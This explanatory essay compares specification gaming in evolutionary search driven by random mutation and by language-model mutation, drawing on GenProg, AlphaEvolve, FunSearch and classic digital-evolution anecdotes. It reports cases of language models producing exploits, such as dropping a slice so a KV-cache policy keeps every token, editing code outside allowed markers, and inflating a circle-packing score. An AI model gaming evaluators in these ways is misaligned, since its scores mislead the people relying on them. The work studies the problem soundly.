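# Specification gaming under blind mutation and under language-model mutation

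## Evolutionary search and how it comes to game its evaluator

In evolutionary search, a computer scores a population of candidate solutions to a problem, makes altered copies of the better ones, discards most of the rest, and repeats this for many rounds. Researchers have used it to design lenses, shape walking robots and repair faulty software. For most of the method's history, the alterations were random. Since 2022, several prominent systems have instead used a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code, to read a candidate and write a changed version.

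Evolutionary search optimises a score that is only a proxy for what the designer wanted. If a candidate can score well without doing the job, the search will tend to find it and then fill the population with its descendants. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. It happened often with random mutations, and it also happens when language models generate the mutations. It is less clear whether using a language model makes the problem worse, and what "worse" would mean here.

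### One generation

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, lists three ingredients of evolution: replication, variation and selection. On a computer, replication means copying a data structure, variation means perturbing the copy, and selection means applying a rule that determines which candidates get copied.

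Suppose an engineer wants a gait for a legged robot, and each candidate is a list of numbers that sets how the joints move. One generation then runs like this:

1. The algorithm picks parents from the current population, favouring those with high scores.
2. It changes them. Mutation alters a single parent, say by nudging a few of its numbers. Recombination splices parts of two parents together.
3. It runs each new candidate in a simulator and records a score, for instance the distance the robot walks before it falls.
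4. It keeps the better candidates as the next population and drops the others.

The mutation operator is the procedure in step 2. The evaluator (the older term is "fitness function") is whatever does the scoring in step 3, such as a simulator, a test suite or a judge.

With random mutation, the engineer's purpose, such as building a robot that walks, enters the loop only at step 3. The other steps rely on the resulting score. Some artificial-life experiments have no explicit score. Instead, digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and the environment serves as the evaluator because whatever copies itself fastest spreads.

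### Evolving programs

Genetic programming applies the same loop to pieces of code, and a typical mutation deletes a line or swaps two of them. GenProg, a system for automatic software repair, starts from a buggy program and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes, so variants that pass more tests leave more offspring. Genetic programming has had trouble scaling. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, point out that a researcher often has to specify in advance which functions, variables and control structures the search may use, and that random edits suit code badly. Slightly changing a number in a gait usually changes the gait a little, whereas a small edit to a program often changes what it does drastically.

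### A language model as the mutation operator

To fix this, they kept the evolutionary loop but replaced the mutation operator with a language model trained on diffs, which are records of changes human programmers made to files. They gave the model a program and a short instruction such as "Small change to make_walker function", and it wrote a change that a programmer might have made. As a check, they planted up to five bugs in a short function and had random mutation and the language model each try to repair it in one step. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs. It never fixed all five in 100,000 tries, while the language model could.

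Google DeepMind applied the idea to open mathematical problems with FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). The user supplies an evaluator and a program skeleton, and the model rewrites one function inside the skeleton. Each prompt shows the model two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, and leaves the next version for it to write. With about a million samples per problem, FunSearch found, among other things, a larger set of eight-dimensional vectors with no three on a line than any previously known.

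AlphaEvolve, the successor, works on entire code files and changes up to hundreds of lines where FunSearch managed ten or twenty. It gets by on thousands of samples, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now documents it for the company's cloud users, and open-source relatives such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve have followed. It makes a good reference case because its set-up is so explicit. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list three things the user provides:

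- a problem statement in ordinary language, which goes into the model's prompt
- an initial program, typically a naive one
- an evaluation function, which runs on every candidate and which AlphaEvolve cannot modify

Markers in the initial program show which blocks of code may change. In each cycle, the system draws a parent from a database of past programs, plus a few other good programs as inspiration. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers. The model returns a diff, which lists passages to find and their replacements. The system applies the diff, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its score.

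These are the four steps of the robot example with a different operator in step 2. But the user's purpose now enters in two places, the evaluator and the problem statement. The problem statement describes to the language model what the user wants. If the prompt also includes the evaluator's code or feedback, the model has some information about what earns points, which may differ from what the user wants. Random mutation has access to neither kind of information.

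AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but a candidate program can still game the evaluator by giving it an input it mishandles. Bäuerle and colleagues, who observed in-house experts using the system, report candidates that got high scores by returning a value of an unexpected type. Users may not notice, because a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long each, and people mostly watch the best score.

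### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). A loophole is a flaw that makes this possible, and an exploit is a candidate that uses a loophole.

Sometimes the score measures the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward as specified, without stacking the blocks. The arm learned by trial and error and did not evolve, but evolutionary search can exploit a score in the same way.

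In other cases the measure is reasonable, but the software that computes it has a bug. A simulated robot meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues call such cases "unintended debugging" because the exploit reveals an unknown error, and they distinguish them from "misspecified fitness functions" like the Lego one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* similarly distinguishes design from implementation, since even a measure that captured the task perfectly would need an implementation based on correct assumptions.

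The line between a wrong measure and a bug is not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a simulator bug is a kind of misspecification, because the designer assumed something false about the physics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematics problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon". One source of it was evaluators that replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version. An evaluator that tests finitely many points will pass a function that dips below zero only between them. This could equally be called a wrong measure or a bug. The distinction helps sort examples, but it is too loose to support a precise count.

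### Why one exploit can take over

An exploit found by one candidate among thousands does harm mainly because selection copies it. In the theory of evolutionary algorithms, the standard measure of how fast this happens is the takeover time, which Rudolph defines as the expected number of rounds until copies of the best candidate fill the whole population. He credits the idea to Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*.

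The simplest case takes one line of algebra. Let each generation have λ offspring, of which the best μ become parents, and let each parent leave λ/μ offspring. Switch mutation off, so that offspring are exact copies. The best candidate then has λ/μ copies after one generation and (λ/μ)^t after t generations, and it fills the population when that number reaches λ:

t = ln λ / ln(λ/μ)

The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* give this formula, again crediting Goldberg and Deb. With 100 offspring and 20 parents, the result is 2.9 generations, so copies of the best candidate fill the population after three. In practice, mutation slows this down because some changes break the exploit, but changes elsewhere in the program leave it working.

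This rule uses only rank, so an exploit that scores slightly above the best honest candidate spreads as fast as one that scores a billion times higher. Under other rules, the size of the score matters. For example, if a candidate's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the total score, and 99 honest candidates score 2.6 each while one exploit scores 10^10, the honest candidates together get about one parent slot in forty million.

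FunSearch uses an exponential rule. It groups programs that have identical scores, and picks group i with probability

p_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

where s_i is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero in cycles of 30,000 programs. At T = 0.1, one extra point multiplies a group's odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

To keep a population from converging too early, designers split it into "islands" that evolve separately. FunSearch uses ten. Every four hours it wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the top program of a randomly chosen survivor. This spreads good ideas between islands, but it would also spread an exploit. An island whose exploit outscores every legitimate program always survives the reset. The number of islands with the exploit then doubles on average at each reset until at least half have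 it, and the next reset spreads it to all ten. This takes about four resets, or sixteen hours, if nobody intervenes.

None of these formulas depends on where a candidate came from, so a lucky random edit and a language model's deliberate trick get the same number of offspring if they score the same.

Honest scores also tend to have an upper limit, which exploits can exceed. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, had language models evolve programs that pack 26 circles into a unit square, scored by the sum of the radii. Their best genuine result was about 2.636. When they ran an OpenAI coding model without any check for exploits, the top recorded score passed 10^10, which no real packing could beat. They warn that a single such exploit can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless, and their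 settings show how this could happen. Seventy per cent of parents came from the top fifth by score, and an island held at most five programs, so the top fifth of a full island was one program. After every 50 new programs, the best ones also went to the neighbouring islands, so in a ring of five islands an exploit could reach all of them in two rounds.

But the same unchecked runs also produced a valid packing that scored 2.63599, matching the best from any checked run. Either this packing was found before the exploit, or a lineage without the exploit survived because thirty per cent of parents were drawn from lower ranks. Two runs per condition are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that an exploit tends strongly to take over the population, though not always.

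Exploits can also spread by routes other than ordinary descent. Language-model systems put high-scoring programs into the prompt as examples to improve on, so the model may imitate an exploit even when the exploit is not the parent. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode for mathematics, as Georgiev and colleagues explain, the evolving programs are search procedures, and each new one starts from the best object found so far. If a bogus object got the top score, later searches would start from it. Under random mutation, one candidate's exploit can also raise the scores of others. In one GenProg experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

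### Speed, aim and concealment

The question of whether language models make gaming worse has three parts: speed, aim and concealment. Speed is how many proposed changes it takes to find an exploit. Aim is whether the operator writes a change because it would fool the evaluator or finds one that does by chance. Concealment is whether the exploit is harder for a person or an automated check to spot.

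These questions are largely separate. A mutation operator that writes working code more often than random editing does should reach most things sooner, including both exploits and honest improvements, even if it aims at neither. A language model might also recognise a loophole and leave it alone. Concealment does not require aim either. In one anecdote collected by Lehman and colleagues, randomly mutated digital organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test environment, so they passed a filter meant to remove fast replicators.

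Speed, aim and concealment also require different evidence. The number of exploits per proposal is evidence of how quickly a search finds exploits, but not of whether the model is aiming for them. Studying aim requires the model's written reasoning, or experiments that vary what the model can find out about the evaluator. Concealment can be measured only if someone has identified, by other means, the exploits that the checks missed. The cleanest test would run blind mutation and language-model mutation against the same flawed evaluator and count the exploits, but nobody appears to have published one.

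## What makes a mutation blind or informed

Random mutation and language-model mutation both involve chance. A language model picks each piece of text by a weighted draw, and many older mutation operators also heavily favour some changes over others. Random and language-model mutation differ in whether the odds of a change are related to its meaning or effect. Mutation without this connection is usually called "blind", a term whose exact meaning psychologists and philosophers have argued over since 1960.

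### Blind, random and unjustified

That year the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work, try them out, and keep the ones that do. Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, quotes the two "connotations" Campbell offered instead. Variations should be "independent of the environmental conditions of the occasion of their occurrence", and a correct trial should be no more likely than a given incorrect one.

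Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, calls the second of these misleading because it suggests that all changes must be equally likely. In biology they are not. Some regions of a genome mutate faster than others, ultraviolet light raises the rate, and a mutation can be more common in one direction than in reverse. Biologists still call mutation undirected because a mutation does not become more likely when it would be useful. Kronfeldner takes a precise definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober, under which mutation from A to a is directed if it is more probable than the reverse *because* a is fitter. An imbalance with some other cause, such as chemistry, does not make mutation directed.

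So the word "blind" has covered at least three ideas:

- random: every change is equally likely
- undirected: the usefulness of a change has no influence on its likelihood
- unjustified: nobody knows in advance whether the change is any good

Mutation is blind if its chance of making a given change does not depend on what the change would mean or achieve. This definition slightly extends the idea of "undirected" mutation to cover code. Two other readings of "blind" are less useful for comparing operators. Campbell switched to "unjustified" in 1974, but that would make AlphaEvolve a blind search too, since nobody needs to run an evaluator on a program whose score they already know. "Random" would exclude even biological mutation.

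One can test the "achieve" part of the definition by keeping the parent program fixed, replacing the evaluator with one that rewards something else, and seeing whether the operator's proposals change. An operator that makes small random changes to numbers will behave exactly as before. A language model whose prompt describes the task or the evaluator will propose different changes. A language model whose prompt contains only the parent program would also behave as before, but it is hardly blind, because it favours changes that make sense as code. The definition therefore needs the "mean" part as well.

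### How a blind search finds its way

A search that uses blind mutation can still improve steadily, because selection favours the mutations that raise the score. Suppose an evaluator reports how many of twenty switches are in the correct position. Setting all twenty at random gets them all right about once in a million tries. A search could instead start with ten wrong, flip one switch at random each time, and keep the flip only if the score rises. When m switches are wrong, the chance of a good flip is m/20, so the average wait is 20/m flips. Adding these waits from m = 10 down to m = 1 gives an average of about 59 flips to get all twenty right.

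The operator here has no information about which switches are wrong. It is as likely to flip a given correct switch as a given wrong one, so only the evaluator's verdict directs the search. In *Without Miracles*, Cziko calls this the "winnowing effect of selection" and applies it to anything that copies itself imperfectly, from molecules to computer programs. The same process works equally well for finding loopholes. If half an exploit scores a little better than none, a blind search can reach the whole exploit one step at a time.

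The parent program carries information about past scores even when the operator has none. Whether an operator is blind depends on what it does to a given parent, regardless of how good that parent already is.

### Simonton's measure of sightedness

Simonton, also a psychologist, tried to settle the argument over Campbell's theory by putting a number on blindness. Suppose a person might come up with any of k ideas. Each idea i has a probability p_i that the person will think of it, a usefulness u_i, and a value v_i for how well the person knows that usefulness beforehand. All three lie between 0 and 1. The "sightedness" S of the whole set, and its blindness B, are

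S = (1/k) Σ p_i u_i v_i

B = 1 − S

If v is zero for every idea, S is also zero, however uneven the probabilities are. This fits Kronfeldner's point that blind need not mean uniform. Simonton gives the example of a person who habitually calls heads when, unknown to her, the coin is loaded towards heads. She is often right but has no foresight. Similarly, a mutation operator that happens to delete a lot of code will produce many exploits if the evaluator happens to reward deletion, even though the operator has no information about the evaluator.

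The formula does not transfer well to mutation operators, though. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so S cannot exceed 1/k. An operator with a million possible changes would have a sightedness of at most one in a million, even if it had complete information about the evaluator. Simonton avoids this problem by dropping ideas with zero probability from the set, which reduces k. That does not help with a language model, which assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

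A later version, in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), avoids the problem by measuring blindness by v alone, one idea at a time. Its example is James Watson fitting together models of the four DNA bases. Watson knew that one of four possible arrangements had to work but not which, so v was about 0.25 for each. This measure is easier to apply to a single mutation, at least in principle. A random edit has a v of zero, and a language model's edit probably has a v above zero, but nobody can directly observe the value.

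Simonton's u is a single quantity, but an evaluator with a loophole creates two: the score a change will get and its value for the designer's intended task. An operator can have a lot of information about one and none about the other. For example, a model instructed to pack circles tightly has some information about what a good packing looks like, but the instruction alone doesn't reveal that the evaluator fails to check whether the circles overlap.

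### Four kinds of information

It helps, then, to ask what an operator has information about. There are four main possibilities:

- how code usually works
- what the task is
- how past candidates scored
- the evaluator's source code

A language model's mutations can be informed by its training. The model that Lehman and colleagues used had learned from programmers' diffs, and its instructions in their robot experiment were short phrases about changing the make_walker function. The word "walker" was the only hint that the robot should travel far, and the model had not seen this kind of robot in training. Its mutations therefore drew almost entirely on knowledge of code, which was enough to avoid most of the nonsense that random edits produce but did not favour any particular score.

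A task description adds the designer's purpose. This should make honest improvements more likely, but it may also help with gaming, since a model that knows the goal is for a robot to cover distance can think of shortcuts for doing so. The description does not specify which shortcuts the evaluator would accept.

Past scores, which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both give the model in some form, provide more direct information about the evaluator. If a program's score jumps after an edit that should have made no difference, the jump is evidence of a flaw in the evaluator. But some candidate has to trigger the flaw by chance first. Until then, past scores only show what has scored well so far.

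Only the evaluator's source code contains the loophole, and a model that reads the code carefully can notice a missing check. Without the source, a model can still guess. It may have learned from its training data that test code often doesn't check the length of a list, and it might try to exploit that. Simonton calls this partial knowledge a "hunch". A model that has the source may still miss the flaw, especially when the bug is deep in a physics library that the evaluator calls.

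An experimenter can supply or withhold the last three kinds separately by changing the prompt, but knowledge of code is part of the model and much harder to remove.

People often call language-model mutation "semantic", meaning that it takes account of what the code is about. The word has an older technical sense in genetic programming, where a program's semantics is the list of outputs it gives on a fixed set of inputs. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the programs x + x and 2x both give (2, 4, 6), so they have the same semantics. A "semantic" operator in this older sense controls how a mutation affects the outputs, for instance by shifting them a small distance in a random direction. It needs no information about what the program is for, and the mutation can still be blind.

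### Gaming rate and gaming share

How much an operator knows does not determine how much it will game the evaluator, because the same knowledge can help with honest work. Measuring this takes two rates. Let g, the gaming rate, be the probability that one proposed change is an exploit. Let s, the success rate, be the probability that it is an improvement of the intended kind. (This s has nothing to do with Simonton's S.) The gaming share is the fraction of score-raising proposals that are exploits:

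gaming share = g / (g + s)

The rate and the share can move in opposite directions. The numbers in this table are invented to show how:

| | Blind mutation | Language-model mutation |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| s | 0.0000001 | 0.09 |
| Gaming share | 91% | 10% |
| Expected exploits in 10,000 proposals | 0.01 | 100 |
| Expected honest improvements in 10,000 proposals | 0.001 | 900 |

In this example, the language model produces exploits 10,000 times as often per proposal as blind mutation does, but its gaming share is far lower because its success rate is 900,000 times as high. In general, switching operators lowers the gaming share whenever it multiplies the success rate s by more than the exploit rate g. Someone who reported only the first row would conclude that language models make gaming much worse, but would conclude the opposite from the third row alone.

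The relevant figure depends on how the search runs. If an engineer stops at the first change that raises the score, that change is an exploit 91% of the time under blind mutation and 10% of the time under language-model mutation. But evolutionary searches usually keep going. By its tenth score-raising change, the language-model search has a 65% chance of having found at least one exploit, which selection may then copy through the population. The blind search is safer in that it has only a 1% chance of finding an exploit in 10,000 proposals, but this is mainly because it rarely finds any change that raises the score.

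Both rates depend on the parent program and the evaluator as well as the operator, and they change as the search goes on. Honest improvements tend to run out as programs approach the best possible result. If s for the language model fell from 0.09 to 0.0001 while g stayed at 0.01, its gaming share would climb from 10% to 99%. The share at the start of a run may therefore be a poor estimate of the share at the end.

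A single change can be both an improvement and an exploit, for example if it makes a program faster and also skips a check. Published counts may differ only because researchers classify such changes differently.

### GenProg and borrowed code

GenProg, a program-repair system, is the standard example of blind mutation in software, but it is not blind in every respect. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012, *GenProg*) describe a mutation operator that works on whole statements. After picking a statement to change, the operator deletes it, inserts another statement after it, or swaps it with another, each with equal probability. The other statement comes from a random place in the same program, so GenProg never writes new code.

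Everything GenProg inserts was written by a human for some purpose. In one case, a web server crashed when a request gave a negative length. Another function in the same server already checked for this, and GenProg eventually copied the check to the right place. The check was sensible, but the mutation operator was as likely to insert any other statement.

Kronfeldner argues that mutation can be undirected even when past selection limits which variants an organism can produce. In her account, it stops being undirected only if the *current* environment makes useful variants more likely. GenProg's stock of statements is a product of the past in this sense. A language model's knowledge of code comes from the past too, and Heylighen, in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, follows Campbell in holding that all foresight ultimately comes from earlier rounds of blind trial and error. Still, GenProg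 differs from a language model because it draws from its stock without regard to meaning.

GenProg's choice of where to make a change is harder to classify as blind or informed. GenProg records which statements run during each test. Statements that run only in the failing test get a weight of 1, those that also run in a passing test typically get 0.01, and all others get 0 and never change. These weights come from the test suite, which is also the evaluator, so a different failing test would lead GenProg to edit different lines. GenProg is therefore not fully undirected by the strictest standard, which requires the causes of variation to be unrelated to the causes of selection.

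It still seems right to call GenProg's mutation blind. The weights indicate where a change might affect the tests, but not which change would help or whether it would help honestly. They should raise g and s together. This gives GenProg an advantage over a purely random editor, which matters when using it as a baseline.

### The missing slice

In the next case, by contrast, a language model made a change that a blind operator could easily have made. While a language model processes a long text, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a "KV cache", which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens to drop. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the changes. Each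 candidate policy returned a list of tokens to keep, and the evaluator tested how well another model could answer questions using only those tokens.

Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, compared with 95.7 for no compression. Poudel and colleagues looked at which tokens the policies kept and found that they kept all of them. The original code ordered the tokens so that the best k came last, then cut the list down to those k with the Python slice `[-k:]`. The evolved code no longer had the slice, so it returned the whole list, and the evaluator didn't check the list's length. With the slice restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 69.2 for an existing hand-designed method.

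A random edit that deleted one piece of an expression could have done the same. GenProg does not edit inside statements, so it could not have made this exact change, but it could have reached the same result by copying an existing line, which is one of the edits it makes. The published listing of the exploit contains an earlier line that returns every token when the budget is large enough to hold them all. Copying that line to just before the final one would also have switched off compression.

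We can't tell from the edit alone whether this mutation was blind, because blindness depends on how likely the operator was to make the change and on what determined those odds. The model may have dropped the slice by accident while rewriting the line, or because returning everything would score well. Simonton's 2022 paper uses the term "lucky guess" for a change that was likely and useful but whose usefulness nobody knew in advance. Simonton points out that a lucky guess looks just like expertise unless we know v, the prior knowledge of the change's usefulness. Someone who has only the edit and its score therefore can't distinguish the two.

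The same thing happened in a later run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073 the best program was a legitimate policy that scored 90.70. By iteration 1,264 a version without the slice had replaced it, with a score of 95.61. This time the altered function was outside the markers meant to show which code could change. Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve's default prompt never mentioned the markers and that the software did not enforce them. Only a comment in the file showed that the code was off limits, so the change was less deliberate than it sounds.

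This model dropped the slice three times in a few thousand proposals, which suggests that it does so fairly readily. These cases don't show why, because a habit of shortening code would produce the same pattern. The exploit belongs in the count of g for language-model mutation because a language model proposed it, but it is not evidence that the model used any information about the evaluator.

The same set of runs also shows that a language model's mutations can become closer to blind. The model's "temperature" setting controls how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The run with the highest temperature, 1.2, reached only 20.6, which Poudel and colleagues attribute to noise. If the temperature rose without limit, every token would become equally likely and the model would be choosing tokens at random. Simonton and Kronfeldner disagree about whether blindness comes in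 degrees. Kronfeldner's convention is tidier for mutation operators, because "blind" then means completely uninformed and all other operators can be informed to any degree.

### Mutating the language model itself

Some researchers apply evolution to a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In one method, an evolution strategy, the algorithm makes N copies of the model with weights θ and adds random noise ε_n to each copy. It scores each copy's output, converts the scores to a common scale as R_n, and then shifts the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

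θ_new = θ + α (1/N) Σ R_n ε_n

Here α is the step size. The noise comes from the same bell curve whatever the task is, so the mutation is completely blind. The scores affect the update only through R_n, which provides the selection. When the noise is small, the sum approximates the direction in which the average score rises fastest, so blind mutations can combine into a well-aimed update.

But the candidate here is a language model, and its training may have given it a good deal of information about code, tests and their usual weaknesses. A small change to its weights could make it more likely to use that information. If such a run produced an exploit, the mutation would have been blind, but the model that wrote the exploit might have been informed. These runs do not belong on either side of a comparison between blind and language-model mutation, because the candidates in that comparison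 are ordinary programs and any knowledge has to come from the mutation operator.

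## Loopholes found by blind mutation

Evolutionary searches were already finding loopholes when every mutation was blind. Most of the well-known cases come from the digital-evolution anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues published in 2020. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers involved became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand and good evidence of what blind mutation can find. But the editors were looking for surprises, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection is poor evidence of how often blind mutation finds loopholes.

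Contributors also rarely recorded how many mutations an exploit took, or whether a partial exploit already scored better than no exploit. Both details matter when comparing blind mutation with language models, which can write a large change at once. Readers can usually infer them from the scoring rule, but only roughly.

### Measures that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures with bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that drove the joints. Random mutation could change both. He wanted the creatures to walk, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further.

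Falling scores well because it turns height into horizontal movement. If a rigid pole of height h topples around its foot, its centre moves sideways by h/2, which over ten seconds is an average speed of h/20 per second, so a pole that is 10% taller scores 10% more. Sims's mutations to a body part's size were mostly small, so selection could lengthen a creature bit by bit, whereas walking needs joints that push in a coordinated rhythm. To prevent falling from scoring, Sims started each test with friction and muscle forces switched off, waited until the creature had sunk as far as it would go, and only then started measuring. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* points to a video of "bloopers" that shows some of the project's exploits.

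Peter Krcah ran into the same problem with jumping. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that stood still. So he switched to scoring the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Scores on some runs rose nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, they still weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Even a weak kick counts as a small jump, and a longer pole swings the foot higher, so partial versions probably scored here too. Lehman and colleagues report no fix for the second measure.

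An exploit can take over a population if it appears before an honest solution that would score higher. In 1999 and 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine and scored creatures by how far their centre of mass moved (*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*). Some swimmers gave one push and drifted to a halt. Others started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass. A creature that swam continuously would outscore both kinds, but they beat most of the random creatures in the first few generations. The population then often had no easy route to continuous swimming. Giving more weight to movement late in the test helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

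Sometimes the measure leaves out something that every expert takes for granted. In one anecdote, an evolved lens system performed twice as well as two designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Test suites have the same kind of gap. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which is never out of order. More tests improved the repair. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes a similar case from GenProg's first trials. A web server had a security hole in the feature that accepts data from users (POST requests). GenProg removed the feature, and none of the five tests checked that it still worked. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

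Both exploits may have taken only one edit, since GenProg can delete a statement, and in C a loop and its body are a single statement. Deleting the loop that prints the sorted numbers would produce an empty list. With three equally likely kinds of edit and 100 equally likely targets, GenProg deletes any given statement about once in 300 edits.

### Numerical errors and simulator bugs

A physics simulator advances time in small steps. The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, treats speeds and forces as constant during each step, which goes wrong when things move fast. For example, take a weight bouncing on a spring at ω radians per second. Its energy should stay constant, but each Euler step of length Δt multiplies it by

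1 + (ωΔt)²

With time steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that bounces once per second gains about 0.4% more energy per step, and one that bounces five times per second gains about 10%.

Sims's simulator originally used Euler's method. When he scored creatures on swimming speed, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors gave them free energy that pushed them through the water unrealistically fast. A swimming creature is more complicated than a weight on a spring, but if the error grew in a similar way, each slightly faster twitch would have scored slightly better. The simulator he published uses a more accurate method and takes shorter steps when it estimates a large error.

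Another of Sims's bugs was probably closer to all-or-nothing. When he scored creatures on jumping, some knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. A creature whose corners nearly touched would have gained nothing. Sims patched this bug too, and the creatures then evolved legitimate ways of moving.

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes soft robots made of small cubes, some of which expanded and contracted like muscle. Each robot was scored on how far its centre of mass moved. To save computing time, the simulator based the length of its time steps on the number of cubes, with longer steps for smaller robots. According to Lehman and colleagues, robots evolved with so few cubes, and therefore such long steps, that the bottom cubes could sink into the ground before the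 simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cubes back up, and the robot vibrated its way across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the time step was calculated.

Shrinking a robot from hundreds of cubes to a handful may have taken very few mutations. In the published system, a small network takes each position in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid and outputs whether there is a cube there, so changing one connection in the network can remove cubes all over the body. Cheney and colleagues also tested an encoding that stored each cube separately. With that encoding, the same shrinkage would have taken hundreds of separate changes. The number of steps to an exploit therefore depends on how the mutation operator's edits change the candidate, as well as on the loophole.

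In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even with heavy bombers, apparently without gradual improvement. Some controllers created a force so large that the number didn't fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The evaluator treated zero force as zero stress on the aircraft and pilot, and gave a perfect score.

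Partial versions of this exploit would presumably have scored badly, because more force means more stress until the value overflows, so selection would have pushed the population away from it. Evolution found the exploit quickly, which suggests that many controllers in the early population, perhaps even random ones, already braked hard enough to trigger it. Lehman and colleagues don't describe a patch, but they say the episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software.

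William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and hoped to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The search used their energy model to score each arrangement. It placed all the atoms at the same point, which had very low energy under the model. Random coordinates almost never coincide exactly, so scores probably improved as atoms got closer together, though the anecdote doesn't include the formula. The physicists changed the model to rule out overlapping atoms, and the next run found low energies by breaking a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

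Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures moved so violently that the physics engine could no longer simulate them correctly, and their body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey couldn't repair the commercial engine, so they gave up on fixing errors one by one and instead stopped the test of any creature that triggered too many engine warnings or reached an implausible speed.

### Predictable data, files and processes

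Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that the answer couldn't be built into the network. But they always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved that ignored the objects almost entirely and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. These networks had hardly any connections, so they probably took few mutations to evolve, and a network that followed the pattern only some of the time could still have beaten chance. Randomising the order fixed the problem. The digital organisms that stopped replicating under test also relied on an unintended regularity, because the experimenter had kept the inputs in the test environment constant.

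Other programs can also be part of the evaluator. For a 1997 class at the University of Texas, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, calculated the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function. It won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

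A moderately distant move would have wasted a turn, so partial progress probably earned no reward. But the exponential function meant that a modest change in the exponent could produce a very distant move. If a coordinate is e^x, raising x from 5 to 20 moves it from about 148 to about 485 million. Any sufficiently distant square in any direction would also work. There is no mention of a patch in the anecdote.

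In GenProg's experiments, the candidates ran on the same computer as the tests and could interfere with them. One evaluator compared each candidate's output with stored answers. A candidate deleted the answer files and, according to Weimer, output nothing. Lehman and colleagues report that the resulting perfect scores appeared suddenly, after several generations. Partial progress toward this exploit seems unlikely to have earned credit, since a candidate that nearly deletes a file scores the same as one that leaves it alone.

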